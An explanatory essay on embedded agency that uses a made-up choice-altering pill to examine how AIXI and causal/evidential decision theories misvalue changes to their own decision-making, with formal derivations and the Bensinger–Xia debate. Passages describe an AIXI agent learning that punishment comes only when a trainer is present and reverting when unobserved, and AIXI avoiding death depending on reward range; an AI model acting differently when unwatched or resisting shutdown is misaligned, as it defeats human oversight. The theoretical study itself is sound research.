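# Why an agent cannot fully model how its physical state changes its own decisions

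## The problem, shown with a pill that changes choices

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is a robot whose controller runs on a chip inside its own body. Such an agent's decisions come from its physical parts, so events in the world, such as taking a drug, a head injury or an edit to its code, can change how it decides. Standard theories of decision have trouble representing this. They describe an agent as comparing its available actions and picking the best one, which treats the choice as the one thing that the agent controls and that nothing else explains. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how ideal ones would reason, work on this problem, and philosophers of decision have argued about a closely related one for much longer.

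In this example, which uses made-up numbers, an agent plays five rounds of a game with two buttons. In each round, pressing the correct button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the wrong one gives 0, and the agent knows which is which. Before the first round, the agent can take a pill that immediately gives a reward of 1 but makes the agent press the wrong button in 90% of rounds.

Without the pill, the agent presses the right button five times and earns 5. If it considers taking the pill but doesn't count the effect on its own choices, it expects 1 + 5 = 6, so the pill looks worth taking. If it counts the effect, it expects an average of 0.1 per round, for a total of 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. An agent that takes the pill expecting to gain 1 therefore loses 3.5 on average. Several well-known formal definitions of an agent lead to the answer 6, even for an agent that knows the pharmacology, and the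 feature of those definitions that causes this is there for a good reason.

### The arrow that goes missing

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to the things they affect. For the pill game, one arrow runs from the pill to the agent's brain state, one from the brain state to the decision about which button to press, and one from the decision to the outcome. (Another runs straight from the pill to the outcome, for the 1 that it pays at once. That one causes no trouble.)

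Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use nearly the same graph for any agent that sits inside its environment. A hidden state *s*, holding facts about the agent that the agent itself cannot see, affects both the action *a* and what the agent then receives, *e*. The action affects *e* as well. The joint probability splits accordingly into three factors:

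$$P(s,a,e) = P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(e \mid s,a)$$

In the pill game, *s* is the brain state. The middle factor describes how the drug affects the choice, and the probability of a right press given a drugged brain is 0.1.

Suppose the agent now asks what would happen if it pressed the right button. A common answer treats the press as an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, so that its value gives no evidence about its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with the do-operator, which removes the intervened variable's factor from the formula and every arrow pointing into that variable from the graph.

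$$P(e \mid do(a)) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,P(e \mid s,a)$$

Only the missing factor, $P(a \mid s)$, contained the pill's effect on choice. An agent that plans to take the pill and then press right five times, treating each press as an intervention, therefore arrives at 6.

Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* shows why someone might want to delete the arrow into the choice. Jack needs to get to town, and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine with a driver for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. Someone might then advise him to hire it, on the grounds that he would be rich if he did. Or they might advise the bus, because a man of his means who hired the limousine would have to have lost his mind, perhaps from a brain tumour. Both pieces of advice are absurd because they reason backward from a choice to its causes. Treating the choice as an intervention blocks this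 reasoning. But choices do have causes, as Schwarz insists, and tumours do sometimes change what people choose. The pill is awkward because the agent has a good use for the arrow that the intervention removes.

Two theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, treat this arrow differently. Under both, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. In causal decision theory, the agent computes the expectation by intervening on the action, so its belief about the hidden state stays at $P(s)$ whichever action it considers. In evidential decision theory, it conditions on the action, as it would on any other piece of news, so its belief moves to $P(s \mid a)$. Pressing the wrong button would then count as evidence that the pill is working.

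Evidential decision theory keeps the arrow, but the multi-step versions that Everitt and colleagues define still get the pill wrong. Their causal and evidential agents both score a plan by the rewards it would bring if they carried it out, so both give five right presses a score of 5. If the rounds are independent, the graph implies that a drugged agent has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, of making those five presses, but neither agent includes this probability in the plan's score.

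### Agents outside and inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the background with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and he can think of himself as indivisible and unchanging. He is a dualistic (or Cartesian) agent, modelled as standing outside his environment and exchanging only actions and percepts with it. A pill inside the game can change the figure on his screen, but it cannot change Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same materials as the rest of it, so her own choice is, in their words, "just another fact about the environment".

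Most of the debate centres on AIXI, an idealised dualistic agent that Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical standard for general intelligence.

A percept is the observation and reward the agent receives at one step. In the pill game, it might be a light on the panel and a reward of 1 or 0.

A history is the full record of actions and percepts up to some moment. After two sober rounds it reads: right, 1, right, 1.

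A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. "Always press right" is a policy, and so is "press right until a round pays 0, then switch".

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds to which it gives nonzero probability. A world outside the class starts with probability zero, and evidence cannot raise that probability.

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer program could generate. AIXI weighs these environments by simplicity and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

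$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program, a candidate for the true environment, which a universal computer *U* runs on the agent's actions to produce observations *o* and rewards *r*. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets the weight 2 to the power of minus that length, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, and each additional bit halves the weight. Only programs that reproduce the observations and rewards received so far stay in the sum. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step *k* to the agent's last step, *m*. The remaining signs alternate between Σ, which averages over what the agent might receive at a step, and max, which picks the best action at that step, given everything before it.

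*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. This guarantee holds for an agent whose actions actually come from the formula. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

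An AIXI agent that learned the game while sober puts nearly all its weight on programs that give a reward of 1 for the pill and 1 for every right press. The formula values taking the pill at 6, which is 1 plus the result of five maximisations that each select the right button. It values abstaining at 5, so AIXI takes the pill. Knowing more pharmacology would not obviously help, because a program *q* takes the actions as given and computes percepts from them. The row of max signs produces the actions, and it lies outside every hypothesis. A trial dose would not settle the matter either, at least if the history lists the buttons the agent actually pressed, because those same programs predict zeros after wrong presses.

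Hutter considers whether AIXI would take drugs, by which he means tampering with its own reward system. He says it probably would not, because death would keep its long-term reward small. The formula can account for this harm because it appears in the rewards. But the formula has no term for the harm from a drug that left the rewards unchanged and only made later choices worse.

### Three things the pill might do

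So far the example has been vague about how the pill works. "The agent presses the wrong button in 90% of rounds" fits three different situations, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from people having different ones in mind.

*The pill changes what the body does with a choice.* The agent chooses the right button, but in 90% of rounds its hand goes to the wrong one, regardless of the choice. The action the agent's policy selects (the intended action) then differs from the action its body carries out (the executed action). Any process that causes this difference is action corruption. Schwarz describes a physician who cannot rule out that she is about to have a seizure and lose control of her arms. He takes this to suggest that her options, strictly speaking, are acts of trying or willing, and that whether her arm moves as she intends is one more uncertain consequence.

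A dualistic agent can cope with that as long as it treats its intentions as its actions. It learns that after the pill, trying to press the right button yields 0 nine times in ten, so it values the pill at 1.5. If the pill instead swapped the two buttons in 90% of rounds, an agent that knew this would aim for the wrong button and get 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, more than it would get without the pill.

*The pill changes choices made later.* In this case the agent's hand reliably carries out its choices, but the drug makes its deliberation unreliable. The agent is sober when it decides whether to swallow the pill, and the drug then affects its next five decisions. *You Only Get One Shot* describes an embedded agent as a string of "actor-moments", each of which gets a single action before it becomes part of the world's history. The sober actor-moment decides only whether to take the pill. Its successors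 make the five presses, which it can forecast much as it would forecast somebody else's behaviour. A forecast of 0.1 per round gives 1.5.

AIXI gets 6 here because its formula treats the later presses as if the present calculation will determine them. Everitt and colleagues discuss a related problem, time inconsistency, in which an agent plans an action but changes its mind when the time comes to act. They avoid it by giving the agent a fixed lifetime and computing values recursively, so that the later agent never has a reason to depart from the plan. This doesn't solve the problem with the pill, because a drug can change what the agent does without giving it a reason.

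*The agent took the same pill an hour ago, and the drug is now changing its choice between the two buttons.* The agent's model gives a 0.9 probability that it will press the wrong button in this round. The agent consults the model, finds that the right button pays 1 and the wrong button pays 0, and concludes that it should press the right button. If that conclusion determines what it presses, the 0.9 was false. If the 0.9 was true, then in most such rounds either the conclusion does not determine what the agent presses, or the drug affects the comparison itself and the agent never reaches that conclusion.

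In the other two situations, the model describes a hand or a decision that has not yet begun, rather than the deliberation in progress. The agent can write down 0.1 and then choose without that choice making the number false. When the drug is acting on the present choice, the number describes the output of the same calculation that uses it, so the agent cannot fill it in beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant raise a version of this worry about Emmy: she will end up taking only one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to "choose" one that is better than the rest.

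Formal work has tended to avoid this situation. Everitt and colleagues let the agent's model assign probabilities to the agent's own actions, and they require each probability to be above zero because an agent cannot condition on an action it has ruled out. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic. They acknowledge that the model will therefore disagree with reality, and that the environment may modify the agent's algorithm so that the agent takes actions it did not plan. They assume that the model is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent, and they address the planning problems that remain.

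### The main views

Critics of AIXI, such as Bensinger (2014) in *The Problem with AIXI*, argue that standard agent models leave out something real, because people form roughly accurate models of how drugs and injuries will affect their minds and AIXI never can. Defenders reply that an altered choice is one more fact about the environment, which a dualistic agent can learn from its effects. A third group would have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts, as in Self-AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as uncertain of both its own policy and its environment. Supporters of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a more radical departure from AIXI, identify the agent with a program and ask whether the physical world is running it. Some philosophers argue that a person cannot assign a probability to what she will choose while she is choosing, but others disagree.

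## The view that standard agent models leave out something real

AIXI values the pill at 6 when the true average is 1.5. Bensinger argues that no amount of experience would correct this mistake, even though AIXI is supposed to be an ideal learner. He presents his case as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who proposes one repair after another. Some of the arguments on his side of the dialogue are those of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

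### Why watching its own hardware does not help

The argument starts from the max operators in AIXI's formula, which select the later actions in any plan. Bensinger writes that AIXI always predicts that its future actions result from "its having updated on its present memories". AIXI doesn't strictly predict its own actions, because it assigns them no probabilities, but it plans as if it were certain that its decision-making could never go wrong.

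AIXI can't learn that a drug will damage its decision-making, whatever evidence it sees. It learns by shifting weight among its programs, and they all take the agent's actions as given, so the possibility of such damage has zero probability and no evidence can raise it.

Xia's first fix is to let the agent observe its own hardware. She uses AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Suppose engineers attach a scanner that adds the states of the machine's transistors to its percepts as 0s and 1s. The agent would gradually learn how its circuits respond to heat, magnets or a software patch that works like the pill. It might predict every bit of the scan that follows the patch.

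Bensinger replies that the scan is only one more percept. The agent could predict that the cells holding its memories will change and still plan its next action as though those memories would stay intact. A better sensor would improve the programs' predictions but would not correct the assumption about future actions, which is not part of the programs.

People can also learn about a drug by watching what it does to others. Bensinger says he couldn't predict in any detail what an unfamiliar hallucinogen would do to him, but he could study its effects on other people, mice or simulated brains and draw conclusions about himself, because he thinks he is the same sort of thing. AIXI could learn as much as he could about the people and the mice, but it couldn't draw conclusions about itself from them, because its hypotheses describe only computable things and AIXI isn't computable. For the same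 reason, even two physically identical AIXIs that met could never fully understand each other.

I̶t̶ is worth separating two kinds of drug here, because the hallucinogen is a weaker case for Bensinger than the pill.

A hallucinogen mostly changes what an agent perceives, and AIXI's programs predict percepts. Some of these programs predict that the camera picture will dissolve after the agent swallows the drug, and they start with nonzero weight. A reader of Bensinger's dialogue imagined several AIXItl machines in a room with mirrors and a cable into each other's inputs. When an anvil falls on one machine, the others receive garbage from it, and they might conclude that an anvil would turn their own input to garbage too. The formula allows that inference. But if a drug alters choices and leaves percepts alone, the agent has no hypothesis that the drug would affect it this way, so it can't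 learn this by watching other drugged machines, however many there are.

### Whether training could make up for it

An agent can behave as if it held a belief that it lacks. Xia therefore suggests leaving AIXI's hypotheses unchanged and having a human train it with a reward or punishment button. In the pill game, a trainer who subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the agent swallows the pill lowers the value of swallowing it from 6 to 4. Abstaining is worth 5, so AIXI abstains, as an agent that understood the drug would. Xia adds that AIXI generalises extremely well, so after being punished for approaching eight different hazards, it should expect punishment for approaching a ninth.

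Bensinger answers that AIXI would be learning about the trainer. If the trainer doesn't recognise a new drug as harmful, AIXI has no reason to expect a fine for taking it. AIXI would also notice that it is fined only when a hand is near the button, and a good learner would test what happens when nobody is there. Alone with the pill, it would go back to valuing it at 6. Training is even less effective against damage that makes the agent forget the damage.

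These are strong objections to training as a general remedy, but even if they are right, a Cartesian agent can behave well when the trainer foresees the dangers and stays in charge. Defenders of AIXI go further and claim that it could learn about altered choices from their effects, without any trainer.

### The anvil problem

In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AIXI in a robot body drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The anvil is an extreme version of the pill because it leaves the agent unable to press any button, whereas the drugged agent still presses the right button one time in ten. AIXI nevertheless plans what it will do after the impact. Bensinger suggests that if AIXI had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect to see more clearly once the camera was gone.

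Adding programs that halt would let the agent consider the possibility that its percepts will stop, but Bensinger thinks this would achieve little. A program that reproduces the agent's history and then halts needs an extra instruction. If that instruction takes 20 bits (a made-up figure), the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise identical program that keeps going. Both programs fit every percept before the anvil hits equally well, so the ratio never improves. Xia objects that an inductor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 can expect 2 and then zeros forever. But a healthy robot's experiences up to the moment it lifts the anvil don't show a similar decline towards zero.

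AIXI can represent death in some form, though. Some programs in its standard hypothesis class run forever without producing another percept, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.98, one can read the missing 0.02 as the probability that the agent dies. On this reading, AIXI assigns a higher probability to surviving the longer it lives, which supports Bensinger's complaint about its beliefs.

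Whether AIXI tries to avoid death depends on the range of its rewards. Its formula assigns zero reward to the time after the agent's death. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst outcome, and the agent tries to stay alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, makes death the best outcome. With the first range, AIXI might keep well away from anything it considered deadly, but only because of how the rewards were set, and it could still badly misjudge which things are deadly.

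### An agent larger than its own hypotheses

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, finds a different obstacle in computable versions of AIXI. AIXItl considers programs of up to *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn. There are roughly 2 to the power of *l* such programs, so AIXItl itself needs about

$$t \cdot 2^{l}$$

steps per turn. With *l* = 10 and *t* = 1,000, that is about a million steps, while no world it considers may use more than a thousand. Any world that contains the machine has to run the machine, and so takes longer than *t*. As Soares points out, such an agent gives zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limits makes matters worse, because the machine grows much faster than its hypotheses. At *l* = 1,000, the factor 2 to the power of *l* already exceeds 10³⁰⁰.

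It is less clear how much this matters for the pill. The argument rules out an exact model of the world with the agent in it, but a person can know that wine makes her a worse driver without an exact model of her brain. Xia similarly says that a small program can encode generalisations about larger ones. The statement "After the pill, I press the right button one time in ten" takes very few bits. AIXItl can't use it because AIXItl's formula supplies the later presses, not because the statement is too long. Even AIXI, which has no limits on length or time, values the pill at 6.

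Demski and Garrabrant draw a broader consequence from size. Much of what theorists can prove about ideal learners depends on realizability, the condition that the true process generating the history is in the agent's hypothesis class. Without it, AIXI's one useful guarantee is that its predictions can't do much worse than those of any program in the class. Against a 10-bit program, its total extra loss on the standard logarithmic score is at most about 10 bits, however long the history. But the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability. When the condition fails, a learner may keep switching between hypotheses forever, or get the causal structure wrong, which would make it hard for the agent to work out what a pill does to it.

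People who hold this view object that AIXI succeeds by being far bigger than the world it reasons about, which an agent inside the world can't be. They don't mind that AIXI needs too much computation to run, because they accept that theorists can study idealisations nobody will ever build, and do so themselves.

### When the way an agent computes matters

A dualistic agent affects its environment only through its actions, and Soares describes a game that breaks this condition. An agent can take one prize from a box for a reward of 1, or crack the box open for a reward of 10, which requires a very long computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward therefore depends on how much the agent computes as well as on what it does. No environment program in Hutter's framework can express this, because the program receives only the chosen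 action.

A second game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid of cells in which each robot's program is stored in registers that are part of that world. Two robots, Rob and Omega, have five steps. Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will put down its cargo only if the first eight registers of Rob's machine hold a simple program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo on the next step and then wait. A short hard-coded program can arrange this, collect the $100 and get home in time. AIXItl running on Rob's hardware can't, however many rounds it plays, because it writes only to the register that holds Rob's next command, and the rest of the machine goes on running AIXItl.

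This case shows less about belief than it first seems to. AIXItl might predict perfectly well that a robot with the right registers gets the $100, and still have no way to change its own. An engineer could give it one by letting its output be a complete new program for the robot. The machine would save a copy of AIXItl in the spare registers, run the new program, and then restore the copy. The embodied agent could then rewrite itself to suit Omega without holding any new belief about what it is. (If the engineer leaves out the backup, the agent may stop being AIXItl after one step, and the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply to it.)

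The pill is better evidence for the critics. Swallowing it is an ordinary action that AIXI can already take or refuse, but AIXI miscalculates its value.

### The fixed policy

Reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system with rewards, often takes an agent's future decisions for granted, as AIXI does. A standard method tries out candidate policies and compares the results. It assumes that each policy stays the same throughout its trial, though the policy may choose different actions at different times. This assumption is usually sensible. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, runs the same program every morning because its hardware corrects small errors. Many basic theorems about planning and learning would also fail if any part of a policy could change at any moment.

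People make the same assumption about themselves, and it sometimes hurts them. Someone puts off her tax return because she thinks she'll be just as able to decide to do it next week. By next week she may have forgotten about it, and each delay makes her a little more inclined to delay again.

A fixed policy can still describe a drugged agent from outside. For example, the policy could be "press the right button, but after taking the pill, press the wrong one in nine rounds out of ten." This works only if the pill appears in the agent's history. If somebody secretly puts the drug in the agent's coffee, the policy can't take it into account. Another problem arises when an agent assumes that its body will later follow the rule it would choose now, as AIXI does in every plan.

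Researchers who work with AIXI have acknowledged parts of this problem. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observe that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. They show that in some such environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, which puts the agent's survival at risk. The omission can therefore be studied with tools close to AIXI's own, but a theorist's model of an agent's vulnerability doesn't give the agent itself a way to reason about it.

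### What the critics would put in its place

Demski and Garrabrant trace these failures to a single assumption in AIXI, that the world has a place set aside for the agent, with sharply defined inputs and outputs. Real agents have no such boundary, and they can reason about and improve themselves. Without that boundary, the pill can act on the decision directly rather than through the senses, because the decision is itself a chemical or electrical process.

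Bensinger proposes that the agent consider bridge hypotheses, which are guesses about how its experiences and computations correspond to physical events. AIXI has only one bridge hypothesis, that its percepts are whatever the environment program outputs, and it can never revise it. An agent that could revise its bridge hypotheses would look for a simple world that contains something like itself. It could then try to infer which physical process carries out its decisions and how a drug affects that process.

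Everyone in the dialogue treats this as a direction for research. Xia complains that being "more naturalistic" is a slogan rather than an algorithm, and Bensinger admits that the proposal is informal and might have flaws nobody can see yet. Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure that it has the right structure, and remark that babies don't seem to learn like this. Soares points to an even more basic gap. Judging how well an algorithm learns about a world that contains it requires first saying which worlds contain it, and theorists have struggled to define what it means for one program to embed another.

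Xia finally argues that if nothing can do better than AIXI, its blind spot is hardly a flaw. Bensinger answers that people don't drop anvils on their heads, so there is probably some way to do better. This is a fair reason to keep looking, but it is weaker evidence that an ideal as general and precise as AIXI exists. People might avoid anvils and strange pills through instinct, imitation and a rough sense of what they themselves are, with no single theory behind this behaviour.

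## The view that an altered choice is one more fact about the environment

An anonymous specialist on AIXI, replying to Bensinger, denied that the agent has this blind spot. Suppose something happens to the robot at step 718 that makes action 1 have the effect action 2 used to have. The agent means to extend its left arm, but the right arm moves instead. The specialist argued that such a world is just another computable environment. AIXI's hypothesis class has contained a program for it from the start, and the agent can learn that it lives in such a world in the usual way, by watching which arm moves.

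The number 718 takes about 10 bits to write down. If the instruction to exchange the two actions takes, say, another 10, the program with the exchange starts with about a millionth of the weight of the plain program. Both predict the first 718 steps equally well. At step 719 the plain program predicts the left arm but the right arm moves, so the plain program drops out of the sum. The agent can learn this because it survives the drug and sees what the drug did. The halting programs in the anvil example started with a similar handicap but never overcame it, because the evidence for them would have come only after the agent's end.

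The specialist extends this to any tampering with the chip that runs AIXI. If the tampering amounts to a computable transformation of the agent's actions, AIXI can learn the transformation. Otherwise, neither AIXI nor any computable agent could learn it.

This reply addresses the max signs in AIXI's formula, which assume that the agent will choose the best button in every later round. Those choices add little value if the programs inside the formula predict that, after the pill, the best button will give a reward of 0 nine times in ten. Each of the five maximisations then contributes 0.1, bringing the total value of taking the pill to 1.5, and AIXI doesn't take it. AIXI still has no hypothesis that it will choose badly, but its hypothesis that good choices will stop working gives the same value here.

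Hutter holds a similar view. He has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head, arguing that people believed for most of history that they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. The comparison leaves out pain. People who can't feel pain sometimes blind themselves, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until surgeons have to amputate it. Engineers could build in a substitute for pain by lowering the reward whenever the robot risks damage, and AIXI would learn to avoid such situations well before it understood what the signal meant. That wouldn't help much with the pill, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and causes no pain.

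### Which actions the agent remembers

The specialist's reply assumes that after step 718 AIXI's history still lists "action 1". If it instead lists "action 2", the action the robot took, AIXI learns nothing about the change, because action 2 had its usual effect. Likewise, AIXI learns something from a trial dose of the pill only if the history lists the buttons it chose rather than the ones its hand pressed.

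AIXI's definition doesn't specify which actions the history should list. It selects the policy with the highest expected reward from the first step on, which determines what the agent does after any history its own choices could produce. A history containing an action the agent would not have chosen is off-policy, and the definition must be extended to cover it. Hutter and a collaborator disagreed about the anvil for some time before they discovered that each had been assuming a different extension.

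The more obvious extension keeps the executed actions in the history and has the agent do its best from there. The agent then behaves as if a friend had been playing the video game and had just passed it the controller. It saw the friend press the wrong button and collect 0, but it attributes the mistake to the friend and learns nothing about the pill. At the start of the next game it values the pill at 6 again, and it would still do so after a hundred drugged games.

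The other extension ignores the record of actions. Before each move, the agent goes back to the beginning and works out from its percepts alone what it would have chosen at every step so far. The first of these recomputed actions is what AIXI does with an empty history, the next is what it does after that action and the first percept, and so on:

$$a^*_t = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

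The agent then acts as AIXI would after a history of the recomputed actions and the real percepts. Recomputing the actions multiplies the running time by roughly the number of steps taken so far, but this matters little because the agent can't be run in practice anyway. In the pill game, the history now starts "pill, 1, right, 0", which rules out programs in which right always gives a reward of 1.

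A recomputing agent can still keep track of what its body did. If a camera points at the panel, each press appears in the percepts, which the agent keeps. People may work a little like this. A person's percepts include the sound of her own words and the sight of her hand closing on a cup. It is much less clear whether she also has a separate memory of the choices behind these actions or reconstructs the choices afterwards. In some experiments, psychologists have predicted people's decisions before those people knew they had made them, which fits reconstruction but falls well short of establishing it.

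### What the theorem equates

A function *f* can describe any action corruption. Given the action the agent intends at step *t*, written $a_t$, and what has happened so far, *f* gives the probability that the agent's body carries out the action $a'_t$. A policy π whose intended actions pass through *f* on their way to the world becomes the corrupted policy *f*∘π:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}, e_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}, a_t, e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid a'_{<t}, e_{<t})$$

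The subscript $<t$ means everything before step *t*. The sum runs over the actions the agent might intend. For example, the probability of a right press is the probability that the agent intends to press the right button and its hand does so, plus the probability that it intends to press the wrong button but its hand presses the right one.

One can also leave the agent alone and put *f* into the world. Let μ be an environment, and let μ(*e*‖*a*) be the probability that it returns percepts *e* when it receives actions *a*. The extended environment $\mu_f$ takes the agent's intended actions, corrupts them, and hands the result to μ:

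$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}, a_i, e_{<i})$$

For the agent, having its choices altered is like playing a game while a friend in another room hacks in and changes some of the button presses. To the player, the hacking is part of how the game behaves. If μ and *f* are computable, then so is $\mu_f$, and AIXI's hypothesis class includes it.

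Now write $\mu^{\pi}$ for the probability of a history when policy π acts in μ, and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ for the recomputing agent. For every string of percepts,

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}, e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*_{1:t}, e_{1:t})$$

The left side describes the recomputing agent acting in an ordinary world through a body that corrupts its actions, and the sum covers everything the body might have done. The right side describes ordinary AIXI, whose body carries out its actions unchanged in a world that contains the corruption. By the theorem, any series of percepts is equally likely in both cases.

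The proof is short. The probability of one particular history on the left is the probability that μ returns those percepts to the executed actions, multiplied at each step by the probability that the corrupted policy executes the action in question. The recomputing agent is deterministic and looks only at percepts, so at step *i* it intends $a^*_i$ with certainty, and the sum inside the corrupted policy shrinks to a single term. This leaves

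$$\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}, a^*_i, e_{<i})$$

Summing this over the executed actions gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a^*_{1:t})$, by the definition of $\mu_f$. AIXI is deterministic too, and it chooses the actions $a^*$ when it receives the percepts *e*, so this is also the probability on the right. The argument fails for the agent with the clumsy friend, because that agent's intentions depend on what its body did earlier.

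Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same expected reward. The proof doesn't depend on AIXI's intelligence and works for any deterministic policy, including "always press the left button". The theorem therefore shows that an agent whose body alters its actions does as well or as badly as AIXI does in worlds of the form $\mu_f$. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will refuse the pill the first time, when most of its weight may still be on programs that don't model *f*.

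### Two pills with the same symptoms

At least two different functions *f* fit the description "presses the wrong button in 90% of rounds". In those rounds, a swap pill makes the hand press whichever button the agent did not intend, while an override pill makes it press the wrong button whatever the agent intends. In the other 10% of rounds, the hand presses the button the agent intends.

| The agent aims for | Chance of pressing right, swap pill | Chance of pressing right, override pill |
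|---|---|---|
| the right button | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| the wrong button | 0.9 | 0 |

As before, the swap pill is worth 5.5 to an agent that knows what the pill is and aims for the wrong button, so the agent takes it. The override pill is worth at most 1.5, so the agent refuses it.

An override can also represent a drug that impairs the agent's later deliberation but not its movements. Any computable rule for how the drugged agent behaves can serve as *f*, because *f* can ignore the intended action. An agent that chooses the wrong button nine times in ten receives the same percepts as one that chooses correctly but whose hand presses the wrong button nine times in ten. Defenders of AIXI can therefore claim that this approach covers altered decisions as well as faulty movements.

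An agent that keeps aiming for the right button sees the same results with either pill, as the top row of the table shows. To tell the pills apart, it has to aim for the wrong button. If that ever pays 1, the pill is a swap. If it pays 0 in all five rounds, the pill is almost certainly an override, since a swap pill would give that result only once in 100,000 games. A drugged agent has good reason to try this, because aiming for the right button earns it next to nothing.

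A sober agent may never find out which pill it has. If it thinks the two pills are equally likely, taking the pill and aiming for the wrong button throughout gives it an expected 1 + ½ × 4.5 = 3.25. Even if it were told which pill it had taken right after swallowing it, it would expect only 3.5. Both are less than 5, so it abstains and learns nothing. With a single game to play, it would have to be more than 87.5% sure of a swap before the pill could be worth taking. If it expects many games with the same kind of pill, it can expect to lose 1.75 by trying the pill now and to gain 0.25 on average in each later game, so the gains make up for the loss after seven later games.

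Engineers could instead supply the evidence by giving the agent small doses of the drug and tampering with its circuits in reversible ways. Once a program contains the physics of the outside world, adding the physics of the agent's own hardware takes few extra bits, so AIXI's preference for short programs helps it here. After enough harmless tampering, it should expect a much larger dose, or an anvil, to do much more harm. Bensinger objected that an agent trained by punishment learns about the trainer and not about the hazard. But in this case the agent learns about the drug itself, which has the same effect whether or not a trainer is present.

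If the engineers force the pill on an agent that would have refused it, the agent's recomputed history contains a refusal. The agent can then connect the bad rounds with the pill only through its percepts, such as the taste of the pill or a picture of it going down.

### Whether its choices still seem to matter

An agent that studies its own hardware this closely might reach the more drastic conclusion that its choices make no difference. The physics of the chip determines every press, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Some critics therefore expect AIXI to end up favouring a program that calculates the presses from the chip and ignores the actions the agent sends. Such a program may well be simpler than one that needs both a physical chip and a chooser that always happens to agree with it. An AIXI that believed this would have no reason to prefer one button to the other.

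The answer to this view relies on AIXI being uncomputable, which means that no program can simulate a chip running AIXI without sometimes getting a press wrong. The recomputed actions always match the presses if nobody interferes. Programs that use those actions should therefore predict better while the hardware is sound and worse while it is drugged, so the agent would believe it was in control in the first case but not in the second.

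This argument is informal and concerns a machine nobody can build. A real chip would run some computable approximation, which another program can simulate exactly. Soares's point about size might help here. AIXItl is too large to fit in its own hypothesis class, so it can't consider the exact program that would lead it to conclude that its choices make no difference. A rough simulation of the chip might still be accurate enough to cause the same problem.

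### When the drug reaches the recomputation

In the proof, the agent works out $a^*_i$ without error at every step, and the corruption comes afterwards. A real drug could interfere earlier.

This hardly affects the decision about an override pill. The drugged agent gets at most 1.5 however clearly it thinks, so the sober agent is right to refuse. It matters a great deal for a swap pill, because the 5.5 depends on the drugged agent deliberately aiming for the wrong button five times in a row. If the drug also makes it forget to compensate, it aims for the right button and averages 1.5. An agent that had learned about swaps when engineers rewired its panel, while its brain was working normally, would take the pill without anticipating this.

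Recomputing does have an advantage once a temporary drug has worn off. The agent reconstructs its whole history with a sober brain, so mistakes in its drugged reasoning don't carry over. But it relies on stored percepts, which the world can also alter.

Orseau and Ring use the same recomputation as a test for forged memories. If the history lists an action that the agent would not have taken after those observations, the agent can infer that someone has changed the history. In the pill game, however, a record of "wrong, 0" where the agent would have chosen right might mean either that the pill changed the agent's action, as described, or that someone edited the history. The agent should avoid the pill in the first case and distrust the history in the second, but it can't tell which case it is in from the mismatch alone.

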